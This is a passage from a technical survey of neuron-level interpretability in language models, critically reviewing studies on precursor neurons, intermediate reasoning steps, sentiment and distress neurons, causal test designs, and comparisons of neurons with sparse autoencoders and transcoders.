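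The labels are less reliable than the groups. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, but setting that group to zero eliminated the harmful advice. Setting "unsafe pill advice framing" to zero doubled the rate of harmful advice, although the label suggests the rate would fall. A researcher who read the labelled circuit without doing the experiment would have misunderstood two of the three groups whose labels mention safety or danger.

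Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, suggest that much of this machinery may be unnecessary. They have a language model sort a circuit's units into groups using the units' existing descriptions. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On questions that require an intermediate step, such as working out the state before naming its capital, the method produced a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also annotated circuits for 1,000 completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the ones worth human review.

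The 97% figure needs a control, because a language model that sees a question about Dallas can infer that the answer depends on Texas and may assemble a "Texas" group from units only loosely connected with the state. Giving the model the Dallas prompt with a circuit from a different question would show how often it finds a Texas group that isn't there.

### Precursor neurons in GPT-2 XL

In *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) used the weight score to study how the concepts in one layer form from those in the layer before. They examined the first two feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, each with 6,400 neurons. For every neuron in layer 1, they took the ten neurons in layer 0 with the highest weight scores, which they call its precursor neurons. They represented each neuron by the 100 tokens that activated it most on average, using data published by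 Bills and colleagues.

For example, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, had GPT-4o label the tokens of neuron 121 in layer 1 and those of its precursors. GPT-4o labelled one precursor "legal concepts", for tokens such as "patent", "lawsuit" and "defendant". The tokens this precursor shared with neuron 121 were a narrower set, including "accusations", "claims" and "alleging". Another precursor shared "rumor", "notorious" and "allegedly". GPT-4o labelled neuron 121 "unverified assertions". On this reading, the neuron combines part of each precursor's concept into a new concept that none of the precursors represents.

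The proposed explanation has three parts, which correspond to the parts of the weighted sum that a neuron calculates:

- **Priming** is the effect of the precursor's activation. Tokens that activate the precursors strongly should activate the target strongly.
- **Attention** is the effect of the connection weight. It has nothing to do with a transformer's attention heads.
- **Phasing** is the effect of adding up. A token that is on the lists of several precursors should activate the target more than a token that is on only one.

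The reported correlations with a token's rank in the target neuron are very high, at 0.94 for priming, 0.999 for attention and 0.989 for phasing. However, the figures for priming and attention come from averages over the 6,400 neurons, and averaging removes nearly all of the variation between them. If the correlation within each neuron were only 0.1 and the rest were independent noise, averaging over 6,400 neurons would raise it to 0.99. Pichat and colleagues' plots for single neurons do show a weaker trend. For phasing they also report correlations within individual neurons, which average 0.976 and are positive in 99% of cases. This is better evidence, but a count of up to ten precursors seems unlikely to follow a ranking of 100 tokens so closely unless there was some averaging here too.

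These effects are also in the expected direction, since a neuron's input is a weighted sum that rises with larger activations, larger positive weights and more active precursors. Pichat and colleagues present a regression that combines the three effects, but only as an illustration. It can't show how much each effect matters, because the three are probably closely related.

The overlap between linked neurons is more informative. In a follow-up, *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) found that 86% of the 64,000 pairs of a target and a precursor shared fewer than six of their 100 tokens. They interpret this as selectivity, with the target extracting a small part of each precursor's concept. Six shared tokens is far more than chance, since two random lists of 100 from GPT-2's vocabulary would share 0.2 tokens on average. But a pair that shares one token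 or none shows no sign of extraction. The simpler explanation for many of these pairs is that a high weight score doesn't imply much of a relationship between what two neurons respond to.

For the 9,007 pairs that shared at least six tokens, the shared tokens were more alike than those in the precursor's full list. Their average cosine similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the full list, measured with GPT-2 XL's input token embeddings. Using these embeddings favours the hypothesis, because neurons in the first two layers read a residual stream that is still close to them, so any two requirements on a token's vector will tend to pick out tokens that lie close together. The difference was smaller with a text-embedding model from Alibaba (0.68 against 0.59), and there was almost none with BERT (0.91 against 0.89). The Alibaba result suggests that some of the similarity is real. Comparing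 the tokens shared by two neurons with no strong connection would show whether the connection contributes to the similarity.

The studies also cover only the early layers, which are the easiest to describe. Early neurons often respond to particular words, so a list of tokens describes them fairly well. A list of average activations would be much less useful for describing a later neuron that responds to "bank" only in sentences about rivers. There is no good reason to assume the pattern continues through the other 46 layers.

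The most important limitation is that Pichat and colleagues changed nothing in the model. A neuron in layer 1 receives the token's vector from the residual stream and whatever layer 0 has added to it. Neuron 121 and its "legal concepts" precursor might therefore both respond to "alleging" because they receive the same word's vector, even if the precursor contributes almost nothing to neuron 121. The ten precursors are also only ten of the 6,400 neurons in layer 0. One could test a precursor by fixing it at its average activation, running the model on sentences that contain "alleging", and measuring how far neuron 121's activation falls. This would distinguish a real precursor from a neuron that merely responds to some of the same words.

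## Telling causes, intentions and intermediate steps from final categories

When Pichat and colleagues call one neuron the precursor of another, they are describing the wiring. This leaves open whether the first neuron's concept precedes the second one's in any other sense. "Precursor" could mean at least four things:

- an intermediate step, which the model works out on the way to its output (to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may first arrive at "Texas", which appears in neither the question nor the answer)
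- a cause in the world, such as the heavy rain in a story about a flood
- an intention, which may belong to a character in the text, to its writer or to the user of a chatbot
- a forecast of the next token, as with the prediction neurons that raise a small set of related words

Causes, intentions and intermediate steps differ from a final category, which is either a label for a whole text or picture ("flood", "theft", "positive review") or the model's answer. Calling a neuron a "theft neuron" implies that it represents a final category, but top-activating examples rarely justify choosing that interpretation over the others.

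### One sentence, five readings

Imagine a neuron whose strongest activations all come from stories like this one, at the word "coat":

"He had not eaten for two days, and he slipped the loaf under his coat."

| Reading | What the neuron would represent | Other text that should activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the world | Hunger | "She had not eaten for two days, and she rang her sister." |
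| Intention | A plan to take something without paying | "He meant to pocket the ring, but the shop was shut." |
| Forecast | A likely next word, such as "and" | "She packed her bag, locked the door" |
| Intermediate step | Theft, on the way to another answer | The same story, followed by "The longest sentence he could face is" |
| Final category | Theft | "Three paintings are missing from the museum." |

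Stories about hungry people who steal bread contain all of these at once, so reading more examples of the same kind can't separate them.

Whether something is an intermediate step or a final category also depends on the question. "Theft" is the answer to "What did he do?" and a step towards the answer to "What sentence could he face?" Similarly, "Texas" is the answer if someone asks which state Dallas is in. A neuron is not intermediate in itself, so a researcher has to trace how the model uses it on a particular prompt.

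### From Dallas to Austin

The strongest case for intermediate steps comes from Arora and colleagues, who asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer, "Austin", back through the network and excluded 12 neurons that appear in every circuit regardless of the question. They hand-picked 23 of the remaining 257 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and checked whether the model's top answer changed.

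| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the neurons respond to | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English and other languages, Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English and other languages, statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas | Yes, to capitals of other states |
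| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Text about capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | In one case, words ending in "un" | Yes |

Arora and colleagues report that, for the five groups that had an effect, the new answers fitted the group's supposed role. In the clearest case, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Suppressing an intermediate step should have this effect, changing which state the model used but not the kind of answer it gave. The word "Texas" is not in the question, so the neurons can't simply be detecting it.

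The six "state" neurons had high attribution scores and descriptions that suited the question, but steering them didn't change the answer. Other neurons among the remaining 234 may serve the same function, or the model may get from Dallas to Texas without using the general concept of a state. Either way, a diagram based only on scores and descriptions would have shown "state" as a step in the reasoning.

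Arora and colleagues took the task from an earlier study, which had used learned features in a different model, and they find it striking that their neurons fall into the same six categories. The match is less striking given how they chose the neurons, because anyone who picks 23 out of 257 with six categories in mind will probably fill them. Some of the labels are also too specific. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and the one for various places in Texas could just as well belong to the Texas group. Each group also had its own steering strength, and the test used a single question. Steering equally active groups from the other 234 neurons would show how often the answer changes in a seemingly meaningful way by chance.

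Suppressing the Texas neurons shows that the answer depends on them, but replacing them would be a stricter test. If an experimenter suppressed them and activated the neurons that are active when the question mentions Oakland, the model should answer "Sacramento".

Arora and colleagues tested neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, on all 50 questions in their dataset. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals. For each question, they multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. On most questions, changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is an unusually large effect for one neuron, and Huang and colleagues found none like it in GPT-2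 XL.

A model that answers "Texas" has presumably completed the first half of the problem but not the second. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model carries out the step from state to capital internally, which seems right. It is less clear that neuron 8079 is itself an intermediate step, because its label, "say a capital", describes a forecast of the next word. A question such as "Is the capital of the state containing Dallas also its largest city?" would help test this. To answer it properly, the model has to find Austin, but the next word is "yes" or "no". If the neuron is still active and the answer still depends on it, it does more than predict that a capital comes next. If it is inactive, "forecast" is the better label. The best-tested neuron in the circuit may therefore not be an intermediate step, and the evidence for Texas, the clearest intermediate step, comes from two neurons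 and one question.

### The last digit of a sum

Arora and colleagues found another candidate for an intermediate step in arithmetic. They gave the same model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then used the AUC to measure how well the attribution of each neuron in the circuits separated sums ending in a given digit from all other sums. An AUC near 0 indicates as good a separation as one near 1. For every digit, they found at least one neuron with an AUC above 0.9 or below 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 2 had an AUC of 0.998. It contributed 3.67% of the combined logits on average when the sum ended in 2, and almost nothing otherwise.

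A search over so many neurons could find meaningless patterns. Arora and colleagues checked by looking for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal arithmetic, the AUC stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. They did find one neuron for whether the sum is odd or even and one for whether it is divisible by 5, but both properties depend only on the last digit.

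Llama encodes a number such as 95 as a single token, so the model has to combine "ends in 5" with the tens digit to produce the answer. This makes the last digit a plausible intermediate step. But many of these neurons sit in late layers, where a neuron for "ends in 5" might just promote all the number tokens that end in 5. It would then also be a forecast of the output, but for a set of tokens instead of one.

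The automatic descriptions give little hint of this role. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists. One for sums ending in 7 has a description about years such as 2017 and 1797, which is a partial clue because these years also end in 7. Both descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text, which contains far more dates than additions. A neuron's top-activating examples may not show its part in a calculation if that calculation is rare in the text researchers searched.

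Attribution only estimates influence, which an intervention can test directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski build on other work that traced addition in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 94.6% to 23.6%. This shows that a small set of neurons can be necessary for a calculation, but not which step each neuron performs.

### The sentiment neuron and the writer's intention

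The best-known candidate for an intention predates all of these models and comes from a recurrent network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads text in order and carries forward a state of 4,096 numbers. Each number is a unit, which is different from a neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layer. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Its value alone predicted whether the reviewer's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the training data contained no ratings. When the researchers fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match.

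In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) interprets the sentiment unit as a representation of the writer's intention. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write accordingly. A language model is trained only on the writing, but it can predict the next word better if it can infer what kind of person is writing and what they are trying to express. Andreas therefore requires that the model infer something about the writer's beliefs, desires or intentions, and that this inference influence the text it generates, as an intention influences what a person writes. The sentiment unit meets both conditions, since it predicts the ratings and controls the output.

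But a unit that tracks how positive the wording has been so far would meet them too, because reviews that begin positively usually stay positive. Andreas can reply that a rating is closer to the reviewer's attitude than the wording is, but in most reviews the attitude and the wording agree. The informative reviews are those where they differ, such as "Everyone told me this was the best kettle they had ever owned. Mine leaked on the first morning." The 8% of reviews that the unit got wrong would be a good place to look for them. If those reviews are mostly sarcastic or quote other people's praise, the unit tracks wording more than intention.

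Andreas also built a toy case in which the type of writer behind each article is known. Some writers of an imaginary encyclopedia believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote what. A linear classifier could identify the type of writer from the network's state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. Starting the network from the average state for one type made it write statements of that type 89% of the time.

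This clearly demonstrates that a network can infer a hidden fact about an author from text alone and then use it. However, the demonstration involves the network's whole state rather than a single unit. The toy authors also only list what they believe, so inferring the author is the same task as predicting the rest of the article. Real intentions can differ from what people write. For example, someone who means to complain can write something kind out of politeness.

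### Emotions in pictures

CLIP has dozens of neurons that each respond to an emotion. According to Goh and colleagues, the happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy", and the surprise neuron responds even when most of a face is hidden. CLIP represents an emotion by combining neurons, some of which mainly respond to something else. A neuron for imprisonment helps to represent "persecuted", and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps to represent "curious". CLIP also combines a "mental illness" neuron with emotion neurons to separate healthy from unhealthy versions of a feeling. This neuron responds most strongly to words such as "depression" and "therapy", and less to faces that look sad or stressed.

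In these cases, simpler neurons come before a more complex category and combine to form it, but they don't necessarily represent its causes. Prison might well make someone feel persecuted, whereas a question mark is only a sign of curiosity. The prison and question mark neurons both add to a sum, so the decomposition can't show which of them represents a cause. Goh and colleagues also caution that the emotion neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion and don't necessarily reflect what the person in the picture feels.

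### Distress and inferred traits in language models

Some researchers have recently looked for states that a model attributes to itself or to its user. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied responses in which Gemma 3 27B expresses strong negative emotion, which they call distress. They gave the model impossible puzzles and told it twice that its answer was wrong and that a right answer existed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Only 10% of first responses scored 5 or more, compared with 62.5% of final ones.

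To find the neurons involved, they followed these steps:

1. Take the average residual stream in layer 30 at the end of the frustrated responses, and subtract the average at the end of the first responses. The difference is a distress direction.
2. Add this direction to the model's residual stream while it answers a short, ordinary question, and trace which neurons in layers 30 to 45 it drives directly. This gave about 100 neurons at each of four positions in the text.
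3. Show Claude Haiku each neuron's top-activating examples and the tokens it promotes, and keep the neurons whose behaviour seems likely to change with emotion.

This left 41 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski then multiplied each one's write-out vector by −4, so that it pushed four times as hard in the opposite direction, and repeated the puzzles. The average rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9, and the share of conversations rated 5 or more fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which test general knowledge and truthfulness, did not change.

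So the edit was effective and did little damage elsewhere, but it may have mostly changed the wording. By construction, the neurons lie downstream of the distress direction, between whatever state the model is in and the words that express it. Several mainly promote words of regret, such as the apology neuron in layer 41 ("apologize", "apology") and one in layer 33 ("guilt", "mistake"). If an edit makes such words less likely, a judge that reads only the text will rate the model as less frustrated even if nothing else has changed. The apology neuron's strongest example, "my apologies for taking a month", is ordinary politeness, so the neuron can be active without distress.

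The filter also seems to have been rather lenient. One neuron that passed it is labeled "emotional markers", but it promotes "credit", and its top examples include the date and time of events. Reversing neurons that the filter rejected would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing emotional ones.

Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that represent a model's inferences about its user. In their prompts, a user mentions a habit, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The model then has to fill in the user's gender. Some neurons separated the answers almost perfectly. One neuron, described as relating to gender identity and pronouns, contributed 10% of the combined logits for non-binary users and 1.8% for the others. But because the model has to write the gender as its next word, a neuron that represents the user's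 gender would look the same as one that only promotes the word "Male". A prompt that asks for gift ideas would be a better test, because the model could use the inferred gender without stating it.

These experiments show that single neurons can vary with sentiment, emotion or a user's apparent gender, and in some cases influence what the model writes. But none of the experiments changes a cause or an intention while keeping the outcome fixed, so they can't distinguish a neuron that represents an intention from one that represents its usual expression.

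### Whether the parts come before the whole

If a model builds a category out of simpler concepts, those concepts should appear in earlier layers, and the category should depend on them. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested both predictions on five image models. They drew shapes in 18 classes with invented names, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, has clean-edged ovals in a horizontal row. They trained probes on whole layers rather than single neurons.

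As predicted, information about the parts appeared in earlier layers than information about the whole class. Accuracy on the class was also close to what combining the parts would give. For example, if a classifier can read the layout from a layer in 90% of images, the shape in 80% and the edge in 95%, and the errors are independent, combining the three would identify the class in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68% of images. In most models, a classifier trained directly on the class did about as well as combining the parts, or slightly better.

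If a model builds "dax" from "oval", it should get the class wrong on the same images where it gets the shape wrong, and in the same way. But in most models, the class and shape predictions had little in common until the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick point out that this is inconclusive, because both classifiers may be guessing in a layer that can't yet distinguish the shapes.

In a further experiment, Lovering and Pavlick tried to remove one part, the layout, by deleting the direction in a model's output that best separated the layouts. The probe for layout then did little better than chance, while the probes for shape and edge mostly still worked. Yet the classifier for the whole class still got the layout right far more often than chance, so it must have been using information about the layout that the probe did not. All five models gave this result. Deleting more directions damaged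 everything at once. Lovering and Pavlick caution that their method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and that other methods might give a different result.

Similarly, a neuron for "oval" in layer 5 comes early enough to contribute to a neuron for "dax" in layer 10, but the order alone doesn't show that it does.

### A test with four cases

To tell a cause from an outcome, an experimenter has to vary them separately. For the invented neuron and its hungry thief, this takes four versions of the story:

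- Cause only: "He had not eaten for two days, and he walked past the bakery."
- Outcome only: "He had just had a large lunch, and he slipped the loaf under his coat."
- Both: "He had not eaten for two days, and he slipped the loaf under his coat."
- Neither: "He had just had a large lunch, and he walked past the bakery."

All four versions use "and". "So" would be more natural in some and "but" in others, but then a neuron that responds to the word "but" could be mistaken for one that responds to a surprising combination. Each version should also continue with the same neutral sentence, such as "That evening he told his brother about it." Measuring the activation at the end of that sentence makes the model's next-word predictions more alike across the four versions. An experimenter can check these predictions directly and discard stories where they differ a lot.

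Some neurons will be active only on the words that mention the concept, so the highest activation anywhere in the story is worth recording too. In a language model that processes text from left to right, a neuron's activation on "eaten" can't depend on a theft mentioned later, so half of the stories should mention the outcome first.

| What the neuron represents | Cause only | Outcome only | Both | Neither |
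|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cause (hunger) | High | Low | High | Low |
| The final category (theft) | Low | High | High | Low |
| The link (theft because of hunger) | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A topic that covers both (hardship and crime) | High | High | High | Low |
| A forecast of some word | High wherever that word is likely to come next | Same | Same | Same |

Three numbers summarise the pattern:

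effect of the cause = ½ · [(both − outcome only) + (cause only − neither)]

effect of the outcome = ½ · [(both − cause only) + (outcome only − neither)]

interaction = both − cause only − outcome only + neither

If a neuron's activations are 5 for the cause only, 1 for the outcome only, 6 for both and 0 for neither, the cause has an effect of 5, the outcome has an effect of 1, and the interaction is 0. This neuron responds mainly to the cause, hunger. If the activations are 0, 0, 6 and 0, in the same order, the cause and the outcome each have an effect of 3 and the interaction is 6, which suggests that the neuron responds to the link between them.

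One story isn't enough, because with random activations the two versions that mention hunger would be the top two out of four one time in six. About 76,000 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would pass by chance. With ten independent stories, the expected number falls to 458,752 / 6¹⁰, or less than 0.01. Researchers who choose a neuron because it fits the pattern should still confirm it on stories they did not use to choose it.

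The table has no row for intentions because a neuron for the intention to steal would give the same pattern as a neuron for theft. Intentions need four cases of their own, two of which separate the intention from the act. In "He meant to slip the loaf under his coat, but the bakery was shut", the man intends to steal but takes nothing. In "He forgot that he was holding the loaf and walked out with it", he takes the loaf without intending to. A neuron for the intention should be active on the first and inactive on the second. The same design would suit the sentiment unit and the distress neurons. The sentiment unit could be tested on reviews by people who want to praise a product but use harsh words, and the distress neurons on apologies from calm people.

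### Changing the upstream neurons

An intermediate step can also have the same activation pattern as a final category, and only an intervention can separate them. The experimenter adds a question to the "both" story, traces the neuron under study back to the upstream neurons that drive it, and then does the following:

1. Replace the upstream neurons' activations with those from the "outcome only" story, which removes the hunger. A hunger neuron should fall to its level in that story, and a theft neuron should hardly change.
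2. Record how far the answer's logit moves.
3. Make the same replacement again, but hold the neuron under study at its original activation, and record how far the logit moves now.

If the logit falls by 3 in step 2 and by only 1 in step 3, about two thirds of the effect passes through the neuron. The two stories need the same number of tokens so that every activation in one has a counterpart in the other.

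The same neuron could pass or fail as a precursor depending on the question. If the story continues with "The crime he committed is called", the model can infer theft from the loaf and the coat, and removing the hunger may change nothing. The hunger neuron would then represent a cause in the world but not a step in this computation. If the story continues with "He did it because he was", hunger is the final answer. If it continues with "The judge will probably be", the model might use the hunger to reach "lenient", which would make the neuron an intermediate step.

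### Cues that go with the cause

A neuron can pass much of this test by responding to something that only accompanies the cause. Suppose the neuron responds to a period of waiting, as in "for two days", rather than to hunger. It would still be active in the two stories that mention hunger and inactive in the others. It could also pass the intervention, since a model may use a cue that usually accompanies the cause.

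The remedy is to include stories where the cue and the cause appear separately. Some should describe hunger in other words ("his stomach ached"), and others should include the cue without the hunger ("he had not shaved for two days"). Hunger also tends to go with poverty, so the set should include a hungry rich man lost in the mountains and a poor man who has just eaten.

Lovering and Pavlick's images show why this matters. In one version of their dataset, each class usually appeared in its own colour. Without this link between colour and class, the models had identified about 98% of images correctly. When colour matched class in 99% of the training images, the pretrained models identified about 75% of test images in which colour no longer indicated the class. They had learned the shapes but had also come to rely on colour, which testing only on images with the usual colours would not have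 revealed. Even when colour matched class in every training image, these models went by shape about half the time.

The sentence "He had not eaten for two days, and he slipped the loaf under his coat to win a bet" also separates hunger from hunger as a motive. It includes both hunger and theft, but the hunger is not the reason for the theft. A hunger neuron should be as active as before, and a neuron for hunger as a motive for theft should be less active. Each such test rules out only the cues that its designer thought to include, so "hunger" is a safer label than "motive for theft" until a neuron has passed many of them.

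## Comparing neurons with learned features

After 2023, much of the field moved from neurons to learned features, mainly because so many neurons are polysemantic. Researchers obtain these features by training a separate network to re-express a model's activations. Since 2025, several groups have compared neurons and learned features more carefully, and a large share of the learned features active in late layers turn out to be near copies of single neurons.

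### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector x from one place in a finished model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which researchers call a dictionary. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which works like a neuron's read-in vector, and a decoder vector dᵢ of length 1, which works like a write-out vector:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

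x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these over billions of examples to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much that matters.

The penalty moves the dictionary's directions away from the neuron axes. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, feature B had the direction (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains this direction can rebuild B with one feature at an activation of 1. A dictionary made of the neuron axes needs one feature for the negative side of neuron 1 at 0.5 and another for the positive side of neuron 2 at 0.87, for a total of 1.37. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has the smaller penalty. If most inputs contain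 only one of A, B and C, training should therefore find those three directions.

The autoencoder has found the right features, but it still reconstructs x imperfectly when they occur together. When A and B are both present, x is (0.5, 0.87). If each encoder vector equals its decoder vector and the constants are zero, the autoencoder gives A and B activations of 0.5 each and reconstructs x as (0.25, 0.43), half its actual value.

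Many newer dictionaries limit feature activations more directly. TopK versions keep only the k largest on each token, and JumpReLU versions set an activation to zero unless it exceeds that feature's learned threshold.

A transcoder has the same structure but a different task. It reads the input x of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output y:

ŷ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ, with fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

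A transcoder predicts a layer's output y from the layer's input, and its error is ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction. An SAE describes what a vector contains, whereas a transcoder approximates the layer's computation, so researchers can substitute it for the layer when tracing a circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model whose feed-forward neurons are sparse by design, so the correct units are known in advance. The dictionaries had as many features as the layer had neurons (8,192), so an SAE could in principle have copied every neuron's write-out vector. The transcoder still recovered the units better on every measure and in every configuration. An SAE receives as input the vector it has to rebuild, so any sparse code that reconstructs the vector is enough, but a transcoder also has to learn which input patterns activate each unit.

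### The case against neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made the most influential argument for learned features in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on the activations of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely.

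One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. No neuron does anything similar, and the one whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction draws on at least 27 neurons, so someone who studied only individual neurons would not have found it.

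To compare typical units, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The score reflected how specific and consistent an explanation was and whether it fitted the tokens that the unit promotes. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The researcher rated only 162 units, but features also did better in an automatic test, in which Claude read a description of each unit and judged whether the unit would promote a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

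Bricken and colleagues also explain why a neuron may be polysemantic even without superposition. In their example, four features (A, B, C and D) never occur together, are equally common, and each predict a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This is a good reason not to expect that merely forcing a model to use fewer neurons at once will make each one respond to a single feature.

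Studies of larger models reached the same conclusion about ratings. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features clearly more interpretable and more specific. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to predict from a unit's description which passages, or which tokens in a passage, activate the unit. SAE features scored well above neurons. Counting only the most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' scores, but they stayed below those of the features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found transcoders more interpretable than SAEs that reconstructed equally well.

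### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They treated a feed-forward layer as a dictionary, with neuron activations as the features, and ran a standard set of SAE tests on it. In one version, they kept only the ten largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero.

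The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The description score is how accurately a language model predicts which new passages activate a unit when given a description of that unit. For the last column, a human judge looked at the top ten texts for each of 50 units.

| Units | Description score | Variance of the layer's output explained | Interpretable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
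| All neurons | 0.71 | 100% | 14 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.77 | 16% | 18 |
| SAE features | 0.78 | 70% | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 64% | 27 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | – | – |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features have only a limited advantage. The last row makes the gap look larger, though, because an untrained layer already scores 0.68. Relative to that baseline, ordinary neurons gain 0.03 and SAE features 0.10. The ten strongest neurons come close to the SAE, but they account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. The comparison supports the claim that a neuron is about as easy to describe as a learned feature when the neuron is among the most active in its layer, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the neuron's activity.

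The human ratings also differ more between groups than the paper's title suggests. Raters found transcoder features interpretable almost twice as often as neurons, a difference that is unlikely to be chance even with 50 of each. Ye and colleagues put more weight on how many units responded to a concept instead of a surface pattern such as a particular word. The four groups were close on that count, with 8 to 11 units each. SAE features did no better than neurons in this test, a very different result from the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The choice of examples may explain part of this, since top-activating examples make neurons look more interpretable than they are, and Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations.

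### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Ratings measure how readable a unit is. Arora and colleagues asked instead how many units are needed to account for a behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Some of their sentences put a misleading noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". They chose units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

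Circuits made of neurons had seemed far larger than circuits made of SAE features, mostly because the neuron circuits were measured using the layer's output coordinates instead of its neuron activations. Using the activations made them a hundred times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when integrated gradients was the attribution method, but RelP closed the remaining gap with a circuit of about 200 neurons.

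Arora and colleagues applied the same improved method to the SAEs, but it only slightly helped those trained on feed-forward outputs. They also let SAE circuits include the error term, which is the part of a vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Nobody can interpret this term, and neuron circuits don't need one. The results held when they scored units without matched pairs of sentences, and further experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported them.

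This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be small. It doesn't show that the 200 neurons are individually readable, because the test doesn't use their descriptions. Grammatical number is also so common in text that a model can dedicate neurons to it, as BERT's plural neuron suggests. A rarer distinction might be spread over many more neurons.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski offer an explanation for why neurons do so well. They traced the same prompts with neurons and with transcoder features and found that many of the features had a matching neuron, with similar top examples, promoted tokens and connections.

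Matching a gated neuron to a learned feature requires a single read-in direction, but the neuron has two, the gate's vector v and a second vector r. Let g and u be the input's dot products with v and r. When g is large, the activation is roughly g · u, and its gradient is u · v + g · r. If g and u are both 3, the gradient is 3(v + r), so large positive activations come from inputs along v + r. If u is −3 instead, the strongest negative activations come from inputs along v − r. A gated neuron therefore counts as two units, one for each sign, which write in opposite directions.

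A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a high cosine similarity with the same signed neuron, above 0.7 in most of the analyses and above 0.6 in some. In Gemma 3 4B these vectors have 2,560 dimensions, so two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even the best of 20,480 random matches would rarely reach 0.1. Chance therefore cannot explain similarities above 0.6. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features formed a cluster clearly separate from the other features.

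The table gives the percentage of all feature activations that come from neuron features, for some of the 13 publicly available transcoders in the study.

| Model | First half of the layers, threshold 0.7 | Second half, threshold 0.7 | Two thirds of the way up, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27 | 48 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 53 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 43 | 74 |
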